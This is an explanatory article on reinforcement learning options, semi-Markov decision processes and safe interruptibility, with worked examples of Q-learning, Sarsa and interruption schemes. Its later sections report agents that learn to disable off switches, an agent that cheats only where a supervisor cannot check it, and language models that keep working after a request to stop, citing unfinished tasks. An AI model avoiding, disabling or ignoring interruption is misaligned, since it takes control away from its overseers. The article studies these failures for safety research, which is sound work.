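# Interrupting multi-step actions in reinforcement learning: options, semi-Markov decision processes and safe interruptibility

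## What are options and semi-Markov decision processes?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the simplest models, the agent makes a new decision at every time step. Many agents instead choose a course of action, such as driving to a charging station, and follow it for many steps before choosing again. Researchers call such a course of action an option. They model the choice among options as a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem in which each choice lasts a variable number of steps.

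People who supervise a learning agent may need to stop it partway through a task, and an agent that loses reward each time may learn to prevent this. An agent is safely interruptible if it does not learn from these interruptions to avoid or seek them. Researchers have defined this property and proved it for agents that decide one step at a time. An agent in the middle of an option is a harder case, because its next action depends on an earlier choice and because some learning methods learn nothing from an option until it ends.

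### States, rewards and values

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes the state s of its environment and takes an action a. The environment then produces a numerical reward r and a next state s′. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

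The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives less weight to later rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

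Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates discounting with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. Entering the lower exit earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns nothing. With γ = 0, only the move into the lower exit has any value. With γ = 1, the values don't guide an agent in the middle cell, because a step in the wrong direction delays the reward without reducing it. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell, so an agent that picks the highest value at each step takes the shortest path to the lower exit.

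The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, a recursive rule in which the optimal value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knows these values can take the action with the highest value without further planning.

### Two ways of learning values

An agent that does not know how its environment works can estimate action values from experience. Q-learning does so with one small correction after every step:

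Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Sarsa, a close relative, takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and uses this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes next. Suppose that an agent in Murphy's corridor already has the correct values, moves down from the middle cell to the bottom cell, and then steps back up as an experiment. Q-learning moves the estimate for moving down towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it uses the value of the best action in the bottom cell, which is 1. Sarsa moves the estimate towards 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because it uses the value of stepping back up, which is 0.81.

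Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent behaves in some other way. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploratory actions. When there are finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Sarsa converges to the same values if the agent also gradually stops exploring. The difference between the two methods lasts when something other than fading exploration keeps changing the agent's actions, as a human operator might.

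### The three parts of an option

An MDP has no notion of a course of action that persists. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out to find the smallest extension of the framework that would supply one. Their examples of options range from muscle twitches to picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. An option consists of three things:

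- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which selects the actions while the option is running;
- a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives there.

Once the agent has started an option, it draws an action from π and the environment moves to a new state. The option ends in that state with probability β. Otherwise, the agent draws another action from π and the process repeats. A single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step (β = 1 everywhere), so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options.

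The standard illustration is a grid of cells divided into four rooms, with narrow hallways joining them. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3, and with probability 1/3 the agent slips in one of the other three directions; if a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. Sutton and colleagues gave this agent eight hallway options, two in each room, with one for each hallway leading out of the room. A hallway option's policy follows a shortest path to its hallway while keeping the risk of stumbling into the other one low. The option's termination condition is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside it, including the hallways. The agent may start the option from any cell in the room or from the room's other hallway.

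Later papers have kept the definition and often simplified it. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) drops the initiation set, so every option can start in any state. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) keeps all three parts and applies them to neural networks that route each input to a few specialised sub-networks.

### Choosing among options

An agent with several options needs a higher-level rule, the policy over options, to choose among them based on the current state. In the most common arrangement, this policy chooses an option, the option governs every action until its own termination condition ends it, and only then does the policy choose again. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls this arrangement by its usual name, call-and-return execution. The name comes from an analogy with a computer program that calls a subroutine and waits for it to return. An option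 boundary is the moment when one option has ended and the agent picks the next.

Call-and-return saves computation because the agent chooses an option only when the previous one ends. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) identify the drawback that the agent cannot abandon an option partway through, even when the situation has changed and the option has become a poor choice.

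Options made planning much faster in the four rooms. Sutton and colleagues placed a goal in one of the hallways and computed state values by repeated sweeps over the whole grid. Correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep with single moves and by one room per sweep with hallway options, so with options every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. An agent that had to learn by exploring also reached the goal much sooner with options, even on its first attempt.

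In the same experiments, when the goal lay in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to hallway options did worse in the long run than one that could also make single moves. None of its options led to the goal, so it got there only when it slipped onto the goal on the way to a hallway. "Optimal" for an agent with options therefore means the best that the available options allow, which can be worse than the best that single actions allow.

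### Why an MDP with options is an SMDP

An SMDP is like an MDP except that the time between decisions can vary. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin. A physician may change the dose at each clinic visit, but visits come at irregular intervals. The paper treats "keep to this prescription until the next visit" as an option whose length varies.

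Sutton and colleagues stated the link between the two frameworks as a theorem: for any MDP and any set of options on it, the process of choosing only among those options, and running each one to its end, is an SMDP. The proof consists of checking a definition. An SMDP needs four ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- for each state and action, an expected discounted reward up to the next decision;
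- for each state and action, a joint probability distribution over the next decision state and the time taken to reach it.

The states come from the MDP, and the options serve as the actions. When an agent starts an option in a given state, the option's policy determines the probabilities of its actions, the MDP determines the probabilities of each action's results, and the termination condition determines the probability of stopping at each point. None of these probabilities depends on what happened before the option began. The starting state and the option therefore determine the probabilities of every possible total reward, end state and duration, which provide the other two parts of the definition.

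The theorem requires a fixed set of options, because changing an option's policy or termination condition also changes its rewards, end states and durations. It also requires each option to run until its own termination condition ends it. Klissarov and colleagues note that the SMDP description depends on this call-and-return execution and does not hold when options can be interrupted.

Because options vary in duration, discounting has to depend on elapsed time. If an option lasts k steps, the value of whatever comes after it is multiplied by γᵏ. Suppose a hallway option takes three steps half the time and five steps the other half, with γ = 0.9. The average discount on everything after it is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.590, or about 0.660. The average duration is four steps, but γ⁴ is about 0.656, so an agent needs the whole distribution of durations, not just the average.

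### The SMDP Q-learning update

Since options can play the part of actions, Q-learning carries over with few changes. SMDP Q-learning makes one update each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here the agent started option o in state s, and the option ended k steps later in state s′. The symbol r now stands for the discounted sum of the rewards from those k steps, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The maximum runs over the options o′ that the agent may start in s′, and α is the step size, as before.

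For example, suppose that every move in the four rooms gives a reward of −1, that γ = 0.9 and that α = 0.5. The agent starts a hallway option with an estimated value of 4 and reaches the hallway after three steps. The discounted reward for those steps is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The best option available in the hallway has an estimated value of 10, which is discounted over the three steps to 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The target for the update is therefore −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. Because α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway towards the target, from 4 to 4.29.

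An agent that omitted the exponent and discounted the hallway's value by only one step would compute −2.71 + 9 = 6.29 and overrate the option. Such errors can change what an agent learns to do. In settings where decisions came at irregular times, Fatemi and colleagues compared ordinary learning algorithms with versions that account for duration, and only the latter learned the optimal policy.

Under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best values that the set of options allows. The method treats each option as a unit, using its start, end, elapsed time and accumulated reward but ignoring the order of events in between. Other methods learn from the individual steps within an option. Intra-option Q-learning, for example, makes an update after every step.

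### Markov and semi-Markov options

The hallway options are Markov options because each option's next move and its chance of ending depend only on the current cell. In a semi-Markov option, they can also depend on what has happened since the option began, but not on anything earlier.

A time-out is the simplest reason for an option to be semi-Markov. An option that ends after ten steps depends on a step count that the current state does not contain. Klissarov and colleagues point out that ending the option with probability 1/10 at every step instead keeps it Markov, with the same average duration of ten steps if nothing else ends it first. However, about 35 per cent of runs under this rule last longer than ten steps, which the time-out never allows.

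A fixed sequence of actions, such as "up, up, right", is also semi-Markov. An agent that bumps into a wall on its first move is still in the cell where it started, but its next action is the second in the list. More generally, running one Markov option after another as a single unit usually produces a semi-Markov option, because the action it takes in a state depends on whether the first part has finished.

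The SMDP theorem covers both Markov and semi-Markov options, since it requires only that an option not depend on events before it started. The distinction matters for methods that use the individual steps within an option. If an option is Markov, an agent partway through it is in the same position as an agent that has just started it from that state, so the agent can learn about the option's value from every intermediate step. This does not hold for a semi-Markov option, and the agent may have to finish the option before it can evaluate it.

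### Why the state alone no longer predicts the action

Even when every option and the policy over options are Markov, the agent's step-by-step behaviour generally is not, because its next action depends on which option it is running as well as on its current state. In the grid, an agent in the middle of a room will move in different directions from the same cell depending on whether it is running the option for the left-hand hallway or the one for the other hallway. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot with one option for picking up objects and another for putting them down. Its arm may pass through the same position during either option but move differently afterwards.

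Averaging over the options does not fix this. Suppose the agent picks each of the two hallways half the time. A rule based only on the current cell could match those frequencies by choosing a hallway at random in every cell, but an agent following it would keep switching between the hallways, whereas the original agent chooses once and keeps to its choice.

To predict the next action under a Markov option, an observer needs to know only the state and which option is running. If the option is semi-Markov, the observer also needs to know the relevant part of its history, such as the number of steps since it began.

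### Two meanings of "interruption"

The literature uses "interruption" for two different events. In work on options, it usually means that the agent drops its current option early because another looks better. Sutton and colleagues describe an agent that compares, at each step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switches when continuing is worth less. They prove that, for a fixed set of options and accurate values, such switching never makes the agent worse off. Klissarov and colleagues use the word in the same sense. Neither work gives this kind of interruption a separate name, but "self-interruption" is a convenient label because the agent itself decides to stop.

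Work on AI safety uses "interruption" to mean outside interruption, which people or safety systems impose on the agent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider a human operator who presses a button to halt a harmful sequence of actions. The agent then follows an interruption policy, an imposed behaviour that might move a robot back from the edge of a cliff or stop it from moving at all. Orseau and Armstrong note that their scheme resembles the option framework. Both combine a rule for when a behaviour may begin with a policy to follow once it has begun.

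In self-interruption, the agent drops an option because of its own value estimates and chooses the replacement. In an outside interruption, neither the timing nor the behaviour that follows depends on those estimates, so the operator may cut short an option that the agent rates above all the others. Both can happen to the same agent within a few steps. For example, it may abandon one option for a better one, and an operator may then take over before the new option ends.

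## What does safe interruptibility guarantee for single-step actions?

Safe interruptibility guarantees that an agent choosing a new action at every step will eventually learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, even if an operator overrides it many times while it learns. Whether an agent meets this standard depends mainly on its learning rule.

### How an interruption can change the task

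Orseau and Armstrong begin with the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and on those trips a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns an average of 0.5 per attempt, less than sorting. A robot that learns from this experience will tend to stay indoors, even though the designer chose the rewards correctly and the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

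The robot's learning algorithm treats the shutdown as a consequence of going outside. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience does not reliably fix this problem, because doing so can introduce another bias.

Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. A different policy selects the robot's actions, as if the robot had decided to go back indoors. The environment stays the same, so each action in each state still leads to the same next states and rewards with the same probabilities. An agent that records the actions it actually carried out therefore keeps collecting accurate information about its task during an interruption.

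### The interruption scheme

The scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the current situation calls for an interruption, for example 1 when an operator sends a stop signal or a sensor detects the edge of a cliff;
- an interruption ceiling θ, also between 0 and 1, which limits the probability that a requested interruption takes effect and can change over time;
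- an interruption policy π_INT, which selects the agent's actions during an interruption.

If π is the base policy, meaning what the agent would do without interruptions, then the agent's actual behaviour at time t is

INTθ(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

Suppose the operator is pressing the button, so I = 1, and θ = 0.9. If the base policy always moves forward and the interruption policy always stands still, the agent stands still with probability 0.9 and moves forward with probability 0.1.

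I and θ describe how the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it, so the agent's designer can set them. The ceiling has to stay below 1 during learning because an agent that always yields in some state may never try its other actions there, and so can't learn their value. It has to approach 1 because operators need a button that works. The drawback of the guarantee is that some requests to stop have no effect while the agent is learning.

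The scheme makes a new, independent draw at every step, so an interruption has no fixed length and lasts until a draw fails. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the probability that the interruption policy controls ten steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Interruptions therefore only partly resemble options, because the scheme has no termination condition. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, adds one, a probability that the supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps.

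### What the definition requires

The formal definition compares two possible futures. Let an agent learn with interruptions until time t, and then suppose that the interruptions stop for good. In one future the agent carries on with its base policy, and in the other it switches to the optimal policy. Both start from the same history, the one that the interrupted agent produced. The difference between their values must vanish:

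V(optimal policy after that history) − V(base policy after that history) → 0 as t → ∞

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, this holds for some sequence of ceilings tending to 1. The strong version requires the difference to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time, so the agent can keep exploring indefinitely.

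Because both futures start from the same point, the definition requires only that the agent act well from where it is now. It does not count reward the agent lost during past interruptions, or the disadvantage of being left in a bad position. MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, summarised the aim in 2016 as an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again.

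An agent that already knows the optimal policy meets the definition trivially, so a designer could train an agent without interruptions and add the override mechanism afterwards. The definition matters when people need to interrupt an agent that is still learning.

### A policy that earns more by avoiding interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show the problem with choosing the agent that earns the most reward given that people will interrupt it. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and takes it to the second state. In the second state, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions occur only in the second state, where they force the agent to take b.

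Without interruptions, the best policy is always to choose a, which earns 1 at every step and has a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. When θ is at least 0.5, the first step still earns 1, but the second earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, so the total is below 1.75. An agent that always chooses b in the first state earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 1.8.

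The agent that maximises its actual reward therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the optimal uninterrupted policy, and this difference does not shrink to zero over time, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to keep moving into the second state, even though this lowers its actual reward.

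### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The two learning rules behave differently in the same example. When Q-learning updates the value of action a in the first state, it uses the value of the best action in the second state, whatever the agent does there. That action is worth 2, so the estimate for a converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the estimate for b converges to 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent therefore prefers a, as it would without interruptions.

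Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. As θ approaches 1, that action is almost always the forced b, which earns 0 and is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The estimate for a in the first state therefore converges to at most about 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid the place where interruptions happen. In general, Sarsa's estimates converge to the values of the interrupted policy, because its updates weight the interruption policy's action in each next state by θI and the agent's own choice by 1 − θI.

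Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change and call the result Safe-Sarsa. In each update, it draws the next action a′ from the base policy, even if an interruption has made the agent do something else. It still learns about the agent's own policy, including its exploration, but the interruptions no longer enter the estimates. As exploration fades, Safe-Sarsa converges to the same optimal values as Q-learning.

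These proofs require more than the usual convergence conditions for Q-learning and Sarsa. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and exploration must fade under Q-learning as well as Sarsa. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, even though interruptions override some of its choices.

### How fast the ceiling can rise

Exploration and obedience conflict, because an agent can try an action of its own only when no interruption overrides it. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that satisfy both requirements. Here ε is the probability that the base policy picks a random action, n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1.

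| Schedule | Exploration probability | Interruption ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| By visits to each state | ε = c / √n(s) | θ = 1 − c′ / √n(s) |
| By elapsed time | ε = c / log t | θ = 1 − c′ / log t |

The first schedule works because the probability of trying a particular one of m actions is at least ε(1 − θ)/m, which equals cc′/(m n(s)). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so, by a standard result in probability theory, the action is tried infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n(s), their product would shrink like 1/n(s)², whose sum is finite, and the argument would fail. The argument for the second schedule has to account for whole routes between states, but powers of 1/log t shrink slowly enough for the corresponding sum to diverge too.

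With c′ = 1, the first schedule reaches a ceiling of 0.99 after 10,000 visits to a state. The second reaches only about 0.93 after a million steps, so roughly one request in fourteen would fail. Lowering c′ to 0.1 raises the second schedule's ceiling after a million steps to about 0.993. The schedules also guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every opportunity, and a faster rise may be acceptable when requests are rare. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the ceiling can rise faster with a guarantee.

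Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weak version for a far more general learner, an idealised agent that no real computer could run but that can learn any deterministic environment a program could simulate. This agent explores in runs of consecutive random steps, and the proof requires infinitely many runs without an interruption. The probability that a run of τ steps is uninterrupted may be as low as (1 − θ)^τ, which for five steps and θ = 0.9 is one in 100,000. They compensated by making the agent start exploratory runs more often, which allowed a ceiling on θ of 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With the agent's original exploration rate, the ceiling would have been 1 − 1/log(log t), which rises much more slowly. Long options restrict the interruption schedule in a similar way.

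### A test for a single update

The original definition refers to an optimal policy, so it is hard to apply when a learner is not guaranteed to reach one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for several agents learning at once, where the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Its alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that some sequence of ceilings tend to 1 while still allowing infinite exploration, and that no individual update depend on θ.

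The second condition works as a test for any rule that learns action values. A rule fails if changing θ would change the probabilities of the next estimates while the current estimates, the state and the action that the agent carried out stay the same.

Q-learning passes the test because its update uses the reward, the next state and a maximum over the current estimates, none of which θ affects once the state and action are fixed. Sarsa fails because its update also uses the next action, which depends partly on θ. Safe-Sarsa passes because it draws the next action from the base policy. For a single agent, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that an algorithm that passes the test and explores enough is dynamically safely interruptible.

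Safe interruptibility doesn't guarantee how often the agent updates each estimate. Interruptions can push an agent towards some states and away from others, which can affect the result if learning has several possible end points. The theory also assumes a separate table entry for every state-action pair. El Mhamdi and colleagues warned that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent towards.

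A learning rule that is safely interruptible for a single agent can lose that property in a group. Suppose two agents earn 1 when they pick matching actions and 0 otherwise, and each runs Q-learning without seeing the other's choice. Interrupting the second agent changes how often the first is rewarded for the same action, so the first agent's updates depend on θ through its rewards. El Mhamdi and colleagues fixed this by telling every agent when an interruption had occurred and discarding the experience from those steps.

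Discarding interrupted steps is safe there because whether an interruption occurs depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens next. Choosing which steps to discard based on their outcomes can bias the remaining data. For example, discarding every step that led to a particular state would make that state seem unreachable.

### Testing agents with an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The shortest route passes through a cell that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A longer route includes a button that disables this interruption. They trained two neural-network agents: Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from its own recent behaviour. A2C learned to press the button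 and Rainbow did not.

Rainbow's result depended on which action's estimate it updated after an interruption. The agent might propose to move left while the override made it move up, which kept it in the same cell. Leike and colleagues had to change the program so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up". Had it updated the estimate for "left", it would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails, and so would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

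Record-keeping probably also explains an experiment that seems to contradict the theorem. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent that earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button and steered the agent away by remote control. The agent learned to go and disable the button, scoring 9,945 of a possible 9,967 points. If the steering was not recorded as the agent's own actions, Q-learning would have treated the lost reward as a feature of the environment.

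Riedl and Harrison fed the agent simulated observations and rewards during the interruption, as though it were still working, and it never learned to disable the button. They preferred this approach partly because they thought users of Orseau and Armstrong's method would have to find a schedule for θ by experiment. The two explicit schedules weaken that objection, at least for small problems that meet the assumptions. The simulation also has a demanding requirement, since the agent must be unable to tell it from reality.

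### Which algorithms ignore overridden actions

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their agents to whether they learned off-policy or on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict the result. They defined a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a rule to an MDP that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule covers interruptions, safety constraints, faulty motors and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before allowing an action.

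They compared four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa, like ordinary Sarsa, uses the action actually executed. Evolution strategies try out variations of a policy and keep those that get more total reward, without estimating action values.

The algorithms were tested in the off-switch grid and in another of Leike and colleagues' environments. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but it then moves mostly at random and struggles to reach its goal.

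| Algorithm | Next action assumed in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

Whether an algorithm learns to interfere with the switch depends on whether the executed next action enters its learning target. In Virtual Sarsa it does not, so the algorithm leaves the switch alone even though it is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified problem under any modification rule, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and, for Virtual Sarsa, that exploration fades. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions to action modifications in general.

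The whisky column shows that an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. To get the right behaviour in both cases, a designer must decide which changes count as overrides and which belong to the environment. In the whisky grid, recording the agent's intended action would make Q-learning treat drunkenness as part of the environment and avoid the bottle. *Discovering Agents* (2022) likewise finds, using causal analysis, that an agent generally loses reward by ignoring how its decisions may be overridden.

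Algorithms that do adapt can do so to different degrees. Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the agent can cheat for extra reward, either in a simulation or in reality. A supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the agent cheats in the simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat in both settings and were caught. Empirical Sarsa avoided the loss by choosing the simulation, where it could cheat freely. Evolution strategies cheated only in reality, which earned the most. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which earned the least, may be the most desirable because they expose the flaw in the rewards.

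### Later tests

Later work has used off switches to test other safety methods. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) examined agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings. Only some versions of the penalty stopped the agent from disabling the switch. One favourable result held when an interruption ended the episode, but not when it left the agent stuck, as it did in the original grid. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent that learned from human guidance never learned to press the disabling button in 100 trials. It succeeded because of the guidance, since a person would not favour behaviour that avoids interruption.

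A good score on such a test can be misleading. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the grids to language models. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but in its written reasoning it misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect. After entering the cell and getting stuck, it concluded that it had collected the object.

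### What the guarantee leaves out

Among learning algorithms, the largest gap in the guarantee is for policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase total reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could easily make these methods safely interruptible, and the results for A2C and evolution strategies suggest that they are not safely interruptible by default. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that in policy-gradient methods, a common type of policy search, an overridden step contributes nothing to the update. Interruptions can still affect what the agent learns, because in the standard form of the update each earlier action gets credit or blame for the reward that follows, including reward lost during an interruption. The agent can therefore learn to avoid actions that lead to interruptions.

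Scheduled interruptions also fall outside the theory. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that stops every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, or that gets advance notice of a stop. An agent that acts as if no interruption will come might start a delicate job at 1:59. People would want it to prepare for the stop without resisting it, which Orseau and Armstrong suggest may need a completely different solution.

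Finally, the theorems concern what an agent learns from past interruptions. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, notes that a sufficiently capable agent might foresee a shutdown before experiencing one and act to prevent it. Such an agent might also see no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Given six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption. Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence too limited to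 show that agents would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic.

Some current systems occasionally continue after a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models by inserting such requests partway through recorded tasks. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine, then cited unfinished work as a reason to continue.

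## What can it mean to interrupt an agent in the middle of an option?

An agent interrupted in the middle of an option has an unfinished choice to return to, unlike an agent that decides one step at a time. An operator who wants to stop the agent can wait for the option to end, suspend it for a while, or end it early.

Suppose that a robot crosses a room in ten steps, from a doorway at cell 0 to another at cell 10. It is running the option "go to the far door", and its moves always succeed. As it reaches cell 4, someone carrying a ladder walks into its path and the operator presses a stop button. The statement that the operator interrupted the robot at cell 4 could mean any of three things:

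- a deferred interruption, in which the robot walks on to the far door and the request takes effect there;
- a step override, in which the robot stands still until the operator releases the button, then carries on to the far door;
- a terminating override, in which the robot drops the option and stands still, then chooses a new option when the operator releases the button.

Orseau and Armstrong's formula mixes an interruption policy with the agent's base policy. If the agent has options, the base policy could be either the policy over options or the policy inside each option.

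### Treating the state and the option as a pair

Cell 4 alone does not reveal which door the robot is heading for, so a formula for its behaviour needs both the state and the current option. Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, treat this pair as a new, larger state. On arriving in state s, the agent either keeps its old option o or, with probability β(s), ends it and picks an option from the policy over options, μ. The probability that option o′ is then in force is

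P(o′ | s, o) = (1 − β(s)) 1{o′ = o} + β(s) μ(o′ | s)

where 1{o′ = o} equals 1 if o′ is the old option and 0 otherwise. If the old option ends with probability 0.1 and μ would pick it again with probability 0.8, it stays in force with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

Each time step now contains two decisions. The high-level decision is whether to keep the current option and, if not, which option to replace it with. The low-level decision is which action to take under the chosen option. Zhang and Whiteson showed that, for Markov options, each kind of decision forms a separate MDP, and that both MDPs give every sequence of events the same probability as the original agent does. They split the decisions so that they could train options with ordinary learning algorithms, but the split also shows where an operator can intervene.

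### Where the interruption formula applies

The three formulas below are short, unpublished derivations that combine Zhang and Whiteson's description with Orseau and Armstrong's scheme. In each, p is θI(s), the probability that an interruption takes effect in state s.

A deferred interruption changes only the policy over options:

P(o′ | s, o) = (1 − β(s)) 1{o′ = o} + β(s) [ p μ_INT(o′ | s) + (1 − p) μ(o′ | s) ]

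Here μ_INT is an interruption policy that selects options, such as "stand still for one step". While the robot crosses the room, β is 0 and the operator's request has no effect. At the far door, β is 1 and the formula becomes the single-step formula with options in place of actions.

A step override leaves the choice of option alone and changes the policy inside it, π_o:

P(a | s, o) = p π_INT(a | s) + (1 − p) π_o(a | s)

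The option "go to the far door" remains active whether the robot stands still at cell 4 or takes another step towards the person.

A terminating override changes the whole decision between keeping and replacing the option:

P(o′ | s, o) = p μ_INT(o′ | s) + (1 − p) [ (1 − β(s)) 1{o′ = o} + β(s) μ(o′ | s) ]

If θ = 0.9, pressing the button in effect raises the option's probability of ending in the middle of the room from 0 to 0.9. Frequent overrides like this therefore also change the options the agent is choosing between.

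The formula includes μ_INT because ending an option does not by itself stop the robot. Zhang and Whiteson describe Levy and Shimkin's earlier formulation, in which the agent makes a separate decision at every step to stop or continue the current option. If an operator could only force that decision to "stop", the robot would end its option at cell 4 and choose an option again. If crossing the room still had the highest value, the robot would choose it and keep walking.

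### What the agent has to remember

During a step override, the agent must remember which option it is following. If the option is Markov, it needs to remember nothing else about it. After a terminating override, the agent can forget the option. Zhang and Whiteson use a dummy option to mark the start of an episode, when there is no previous option and the agent chooses directly from μ. Replacing the remembered option with this dummy after a terminating override would also make the agent choose directly from μ.

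A deferred interruption requires the agent to remember the request. If the operator presses the button at cell 4 and releases it at cell 6, nobody is pressing it when the robot reaches the door, so an agent that checks only the current signal will miss the request. In their proofs for MDPs, Orseau and Armstrong let the initiation function I depend only on the current state, but they note that this is mainly to keep the proofs simple. The function can also depend on the past, including a stored request, because it affects the agent's policy and not the environment.

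A semi-Markov option can depend on how long it has been running, so we must also specify how an interruption affects that count. Suppose the crossing option has a time-out of twelve steps. The robot has used four of them when the operator holds it still for three, and it needs six more to reach the door. If the clock runs during a step override, five steps remain and the option ends at cell 9, one step short of the door. If the clock stops, eight remain and the robot arrives. After a terminating override, an agent that picks the same option again gets all twelve steps. Without the time-out, picking the option again would be the same as resuming it.

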